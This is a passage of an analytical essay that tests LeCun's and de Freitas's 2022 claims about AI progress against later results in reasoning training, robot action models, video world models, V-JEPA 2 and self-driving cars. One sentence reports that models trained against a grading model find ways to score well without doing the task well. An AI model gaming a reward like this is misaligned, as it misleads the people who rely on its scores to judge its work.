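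Progress can't be divided neatly between compute and algorithms, because their effects multiply and some algorithms help much only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that much of the past decade's measured efficiency gain depends on scale in this way, above all the gain from switching from older networks to transformers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose a new algorithm is worth 1.1 times the compute in a training run of 10^20 operations, but 4 times the compute in a run of 10^25. A laboratory that adopts it and scales up from the smaller run to the larger gains a factor of 400,000 in effective compute. If the laboratory scales first, the algorithm accounts for a factor of 4. If it adopts the algorithm first, the algorithm accounts for a factor of 1.1 and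 scaling for the remaining factor of about 364,000. The laboratory ends up with the same model either way, so there is no single correct split.

Davidson thinks the distortion is small when a company compares models a few months apart, since compute doesn't grow much in that time. The distortion therefore does little to weaken Kaplan's claim about recent models, but it is a much bigger problem for a comparison between 2022 and 2026.

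Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of public model recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better model recipes reduced it only 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, so the experiment would understate the benefit of an algorithm that works well only at larger scale. The benchmarks were also fairly easy. Still, the result supports de Freitas, who put "INNOVATIVE DATA" in capital letters.

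This evidence refutes the narrow reading of de Freitas's claim, that bigger models alone would be enough, but it counts much less against the wide reading. "Algorithmic progress" in these estimates mostly means getting the same ability for less compute, and de Freitas had asked for more compute-efficient models. In Todd's summary, progress came from pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computing at the time of answering, and the software that turns a model into an agent. Someone who believed de Freitas in 2022 would have found little to object to in that list apart from reinforcement learning.

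### Is reinforcement learning a missing concept?

So the argument comes down to whether reinforcement learning with checkable rewards was one of LeCun's missing concepts.

A workable test of whether the principle was missing in May 2022 is whether researchers already knew it, and they did. PPO, the reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek's method simplifies, dates from 2017. DeepSeek's version, which a related team published in 2024, drops a second large network that PPO uses to estimate how well an attempt is going, and compares attempts with each other instead. This saves a lot of memory but is hardly a new view of intelligence. Wei and colleagues had shown in January 2022 that language models do better at hard problems when they write out their steps. In March 2022, two months before the exchange, Zelikman and colleagues published *STaR*, which already contained the core of R1-Zero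 at a far smaller scale. In *STaR*, a language model writes out its reasoning, keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and trains on them.

De Freitas's list includes "on/offline" but doesn't mention rewards or reasoning. A model that learns from its own fresh attempts is learning online, whereas Gato learned only from recordings. Attempts that a program has graded arguably also count as "innovative data", another item on the list. Reasoning training therefore fits the wide reading of his claim fairly easily, though he did not predict it in any detail.

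LeCun could reasonably object that the criterion is too strict. His own example, generalised self-supervised learning, extended a method that language models already used. If a concept counts as missing until someone gets it to work, as his example suggests, then large-scale reasoning training was missing in 2022 and arrived two or three years later.

But the looser standard hurts LeCun's case more than it helps. If a known principle that nobody has yet made to work counts as a missing concept, then most of de Freitas's "scaling challenges" are missing concepts too, and the two men were saying the same thing in different words. They disagree only under the strict criterion, which also applies to LeCun's own programme. Planning with a model goes back to the 1950s, and VICReg, the remedy for collapse, came out in 2021. If a JEPA-based planner succeeds, a defender of de Freitas could fairly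 call that engineering rather than a new concept.

### LeCun on language models that search

LeCun also answers that these systems aren't what he was criticising. He told Manyika that "there's no search in a pure LLM". He says some systems do reason, using a method he calls generate-and-select, in which a language model writes many candidate answers and a separate network rates them and picks the best, but those are "no longer pure LLMs". He says the basic idea dates from the 1960s and the key addition has been training methods, and he credits Google's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero with much of the progress.

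LeCun contrasts generate-and-select with producing an output by optimisation, as his own planner would. His planner can calculate which small change to an action would lower its cost function. A generate-and-select system can only pick the best of its finished candidates, and if all of them are bad it has to generate more. This is a primitive form of search, but it has now produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so it seems able to achieve a lot when the candidates are good enough.

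A bigger problem is that the description doesn't fit R1-Zero, which needs no second network to rate its answers. When it scored 77.9% on the AIME, it wrote one answer per attempt, token by token, like any other language model, and any searching it did took place within that text. The selection had happened earlier, in training. LeCun can still say that R1-Zero isn't a pure language model, because its training went beyond next-token prediction. By that definition, ChatGPT wasn't pure in 2022 either, since OpenAI had trained it with human ratings. If each improvement makes a model impure, almost no result can count against a claim about "pure" language models.

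In May 2022 LeCun was criticizing giant transformers trained on tokens, and R1-Zero is one. He has since changed where he draws the line. He did say at the time that reasoning was among the things such systems lacked, and the base model's 15.6% suggests he was right about pretraining alone. But he was wrong to expect that fixing this would require something so different from the systems he was criticizing.

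LeCun's argument is stronger for tasks where no program can mark the answer. He told Manyika that companies pay experts to write model answers, which gets ridiculously expensive as the range of questions grows, and that there is always a long tail of questions nobody covered, on which an apparently brilliant system suddenly looks stupid. A checking program removes the expense for mathematics and code, but it doesn't help with an essay or a research plan. Guo and colleagues concede this. When a second model marks the answers, the first tends to find ways to score well without doing the task well, so DeepSeek kept that part of the training short.

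Results from late 2026 show where models fall short. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI tried six models on its own day-to-day work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Even in the Riemann proof, Alpöge largely chose what to try.

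It isn't obvious that LeCun's design would do better. His planner needs a cost function, which is easy to write for placing a cup on a coaster but as hard to write as a reward for "a good research question".

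## Learning how the physical world works: video, robots and cars since 2022

The results in mathematics and coding hardly test LeCun's central claim, because proofs and programs consist of symbols. The first item on his list was learning how the world works by observing it, as babies do, and he thought machines had no good way to do this. He worked on video himself because he believes that "if we can do video, we can do everything", as he told Manyika in the interview that the American Academy of Arts & Sciences published.

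### What text can teach

LeCun made his strongest version of the claim in January 2022, four months before Gato, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. He gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Anyone can see that the object will move with the table, but he said he believes no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text is "never going to learn about this".

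He was wrong. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released ten months later, could answer questions like this one, though OpenAI had trained it only on text and code. Newer models' answers to this exact question are weak evidence, because the clip became well known and their training data probably includes text about it. But they can also predict what happens to a cat on a rug when someone drags the rug.

Zhu (2026) suggests in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that text was enough because it is full of descriptions of events, actions and their consequences. To predict the next words of a story in which someone drops a glass, a model has to predict what happens to dropped glasses. If the story starts with the broken glass, the model has to infer what someone did to break it.

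LeCun's side has a better argument about precision. Quentin Garrido, a researcher at LeCun's company AMI Labs, says a language model can explain gravity and mass but is poor at predicting exactly how an object will move (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*, a Korean news report). The fact that the glass moves with the table isn't enough for a robot to work out how hard it can push before the glass tips over.

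LeCun also argues from the amount of data children see. IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* reports his estimate that a person would need half a million years to read the text used to train a large language model, yet a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by eye in 16,000 waking hours. The arithmetic is reasonable. DeepSeek's base model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 60 trillion bytes at four bytes each. Over 16,000 hours, that is about one megabyte per second, which is close to common estimates of what one eye sends to the brain.

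Bytes are a crude measure of knowledge, though. Most of what the eye sends in one second repeats the second before, while people mostly write down what they think is worth knowing. The comparison shows that children have another large source of data, but not how much of it they need.

### Robots that imitate

Since 2022, researchers have tried three main ways of turning data about the physical world into action. In Zhu's notation, h is everything the agent has observed and done so far, g the task, a an action, o an observation such as a camera image, and z an abstract representation.

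| Route | What the network learns | How a robot can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Robot action model | $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the next action | Carry out the action |
| Video generator | $p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$, the next image | Try out actions in the generated video |
| JEPA world model | $p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, a_t)$, the next representation | Search for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal |

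Gato's direct successors are the robot action models that engineers now call vision-language-action models, or VLAs. The main change since Gato is that developers start with a large network already trained on images and text from the web, then train it on robot demonstrations.

One of the best documented robot-control networks is π0.5, from the American start-up Physical Intelligence. It takes camera images and an instruction, writes the next subtask in words, such as picking up a plate, and then outputs one second of motor commands in 50 steps. Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.5* (2025) describes wheeled robots that used the network to tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Only about 400 hours of that data showed mobile robots doing household chores. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including web images and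 other kinds of robot.

This is good evidence for the wide reading of de Freitas's claim. The model is still a transformer trained by imitation, and most of its improvement over Gato came from more varied data and a better starting network. It also splits a chore into subtasks by writing them out in ordinary language. LeCun had listed splitting tasks into subtasks as something that needed new concepts.

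VLAs can also learn new skills fairly quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a model built on Gemini 2.0 that succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight new short tasks, after at most 100 demonstrations of each. Recording the demonstrations for a task took between 15 minutes and an hour. Gato had needed 500 demonstrations to learn a new stacking order. LeCun explains how teenagers learn to drive in a similar way, as broad background knowledge followed by a little practice, but most of this model's background knowledge came from the web rather than from a learned world model.

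LeCun has used the same household standard for years. In March 2024, on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann Lecun*), he said machines couldn't learn to clear the dinner table and fill the dishwasher as any 10-year-old can. π0.5 has come a good part of the way, since it can put dishes in the sink of an unfamiliar kitchen, but the chores themselves were familiar to it. In October 2026, LeCun said future robots should be able to perform actions that nobody trained them to do, which he thinks will take a completely new kind of AI system (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

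### Video generators as simulators

In 2022 LeCun told Fridman that "we just have no idea" how to represent all the ways a video could continue. Engineers have since learned to produce convincing continuations one at a time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a world that a user can walk around in. It computes each frame from the earlier frames and the user's latest command, 24 times a second. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes, so if you paint a wall, turn away and turn back, the paint is usually still there.

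When OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, LeCun wrote that realistic-looking video does not indicate that a system understands the physical world. A generator can learn what falling objects usually look like and still get their speed or point of impact wrong, and a robot needs both to catch an object.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun co-wrote, adds that researchers tend to judge these generators by how faithful the video looks, and seldom by whether a robot can plan with them. The team tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator from the chip company Nvidia. Choosing one robot action took about four minutes, compared with 16 seconds using their own model, and the robot never picked up an object and put it down in the right place when planning with Cosmos.

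A competitor ran that test, and the speed is partly an engineering problem. Genie 3, which came out two months after the paper, runs in real time. A planner would still have to run hundreds of such simulations for each decision, so the argument about computation has some merit.

The claim that video models don't capture dynamics well enough to be useful looks weaker. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), a Google DeepMind team used the company's video generator, Veo, to predict how well eight versions of a robot model would perform. They checked the predictions against more than 1,600 trials on real robots and found that Veo predicted fairly well which versions would do better. Ranking robot models is easier than controlling an arm, but it requires a generator to get much of the physics right.

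### V-JEPA 2

LeCun's own approach produced its first substantial robot results in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which follows the plan in his 2022 paper. Assran and colleagues trained the model in two stages.

In the first stage, the network watched more than a million hours of internet video, with no information about anyone's actions. The training program cut each clip into small blocks, hid some of them, and had the network predict the representation of the hidden blocks from the visible ones. The loss was

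$$\lVert P(\Delta, E(x)) - \text{sg}(\bar{E}(y)) \rVert_1$$

Here x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the full clip, E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ marks where the missing blocks were. The bar denotes a second copy of the encoder, whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the first one's. The "sg" stands for stop-gradient, which means that training adjusts only the prediction, not the target, to make the two match. This removes the easiest way for the model to collapse and replaces the VICReg penalties of LeCun's earlier designs.

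V-JEPA 2 is a large transformer-based system, with a transformer for both its encoder and its predictor, and its tokens are small blocks of video. LeCun's 2022 post called this kind of system insufficient. The new part is the training objective. Scaling also helps modestly. Training on eleven times as many videos raised average accuracy on six recognition tests by 1.0 point, and using a network more than three times larger added 1.5 points. Longer training and longer, higher-resolution clips brought the total gain to 4.0 points.

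After this stage the network was good at motion. It beat the previous best system by 44% at guessing what a person in a kitchen would do next, although the right action was among its five guesses only about 40% of the time. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes JEPA as learning which aspects of the future are "predictable and relevant". The loss rewards only predictability, but controlling a robot is a good way to test whether what the network learned is also relevant.

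In the second stage, the team froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video and the arm's movements. It predicts the next representation from the current one and an action. The robot plans toward a goal shown in a photograph. The program samples hundreds of action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps those that end closest to the goal image, and samples more sequences similar to those. The robot replans after each action, as in LeCun's 2022 design.

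The team tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data, and compared it with Octo, an open robot action model from 2024.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These are impressive results for 62 hours of robot data and no training on the task. But Octo is small and was already well behind the best action models, so the comparison makes V-JEPA 2 look stronger than it is. For pick-and-place, the team gave the robot two intermediate photographs in addition to the final goal, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system was also sensitive to the camera's position, and the researchers tried several positions by hand before they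 found one that worked.

Later work shows how much the intermediate photographs mattered. Garrido described an experiment in which a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it. A planner that tackled the whole task at once succeeded 0% of the time, and adding a second world model raised this to 70%. The upper model generated intermediate goals, such as reaching the object or lifting it, and the lower model computed the movements for each. This is the hierarchical planning that LeCun had proposed in 2022, and the result is the best evidence so far that his design does something useful, although the task was short and involved only one object. Garrido acknowledged that prediction errors can build up as tasks get longer, and so does the amount of computing.

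V-JEPA 2 is also a problem for the argument about four-year-olds. It was trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times the hours a four-year-old has been awake, and it still needed photographs of the intermediate steps to move a cup. If children learned physics mostly by watching, the network should have got further. The training objective may still be wrong, or children may learn more from handling things than from looking at them. LeCun partly accepted the second explanation in 2022, when he told Fridman that a machine needs to act to learn what its actions cause.

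### AMI Labs

LeCun left Meta to pursue this programme at AMI Labs, which he founded and chairs. The company reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*), so he now has a large financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end. Money can't explain his view, since he already held it at Meta while the company was building its own language models. But his financial interest is still a reason to give more weight to experiments than to his descriptions of what rivals can't do.

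The 70% result that Garrido presented in Seoul came from earlier research. For the future, he proposed combining the two approaches, with a VLA quickly suggesting several actions and a world model predicting the result of each and picking the best. He compared the VLA to intuitive thinking in people and the world model to deliberate thinking. This combination is generate-and-select, which LeCun had contrasted with his own kind of planning. It would also make VLAs, the successors to Gato, a permanent part of LeCun's robots.

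That combination looks natural in Zhu's analysis, because predicting the next action and predicting an action's effects both use a single joint distribution over actions and observations. Some recent "world-action models" learn the two together. If these models work well, the choice between the routes will matter less than LeCun suggests.

### Testing intuitive physics

A robot can fail because its gripper slips, so psychologists' tests for babies offer a cleaner measure of what a network has learned. Babies look longer at impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen. Researchers can test a network in a similar way by comparing its prediction errors on a possible video and a nearly identical impossible one. The network scores a point if its error is larger on the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%.

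By this measure, JEPA did very well at first. Garrido and colleagues found in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) that the original V-JEPA scored 98% on an older test, IntPhys, while networks that predict pixels and language models that accept video scored close to chance. Even a version of V-JEPA trained on one week of video did better than chance. These results support LeCun's view that prediction in an abstract space can teach some physics from little data.

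*IntPhys 2* (June 2025), by Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, made the test harder by using more varied and realistic scenes. It checks whether a model expects objects to persist, keep their properties, move continuously and not pass through each other. People were nearly perfect, but most of the models, including both video predictors and language models, scored around 50%. So the earlier success had depended a good deal on simple scenes. Newer models may well do better.

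### Driving

LeCun's favourite example has long been driving. He told Fridman that people know without trying it that steering off a cliff will end badly, while a system that learns purely from trial and error might have to go over the edge thousands of times. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that there are still no fully autonomous "level five" cars, although driving is "a task that any teenager can learn in a few hours of practice", and no robots that can do what a 10-year-old can do without any training (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He contrasted this with AI that proves theorems and passes professional exams (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*).

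A level-five car can drive itself anywhere a person could. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, operates at level four, meaning its cars have no driver but stay within areas the company has prepared for. They give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The figures are the company's own, but the gap is large, and the comparison is with ordinary drivers, who are much safer than teenagers.

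LeCun's remark makes two claims, one about what cars can do and one about how fast they learn. The first is becoming hard to defend for city streets, though cars still can't drive themselves everywhere. The second holds up much better. A teenager who takes 20 hours of lessons at 30 miles an hour drives 600 miles. Waymo had driven about 20 million miles on public roads, more than 30,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation by 2020, when it was starting to offer driverless rides to the general public. The ratio exaggerates the difference because the teenager has also had 16 years of seeing and moving about, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

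Waymo's success doesn't lend much support to de Freitas's claim either. Its cars rely on detailed maps, laser sensors and years of engineering for one task, rather than on one general network that keeps improving as it grows. But the company has started to borrow from work on such networks. In February 2026 it announced a simulator built on Genie 3, which lets it rehearse events its cars almost never meet, such as a tornado.

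The cars still drive least like people when something unusual happens. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. A teenager with 20 hours of practice would almost certainly have stopped behind the patrol cars, but would also be much more likely than a Waymo to injure someone on an ordinary street.
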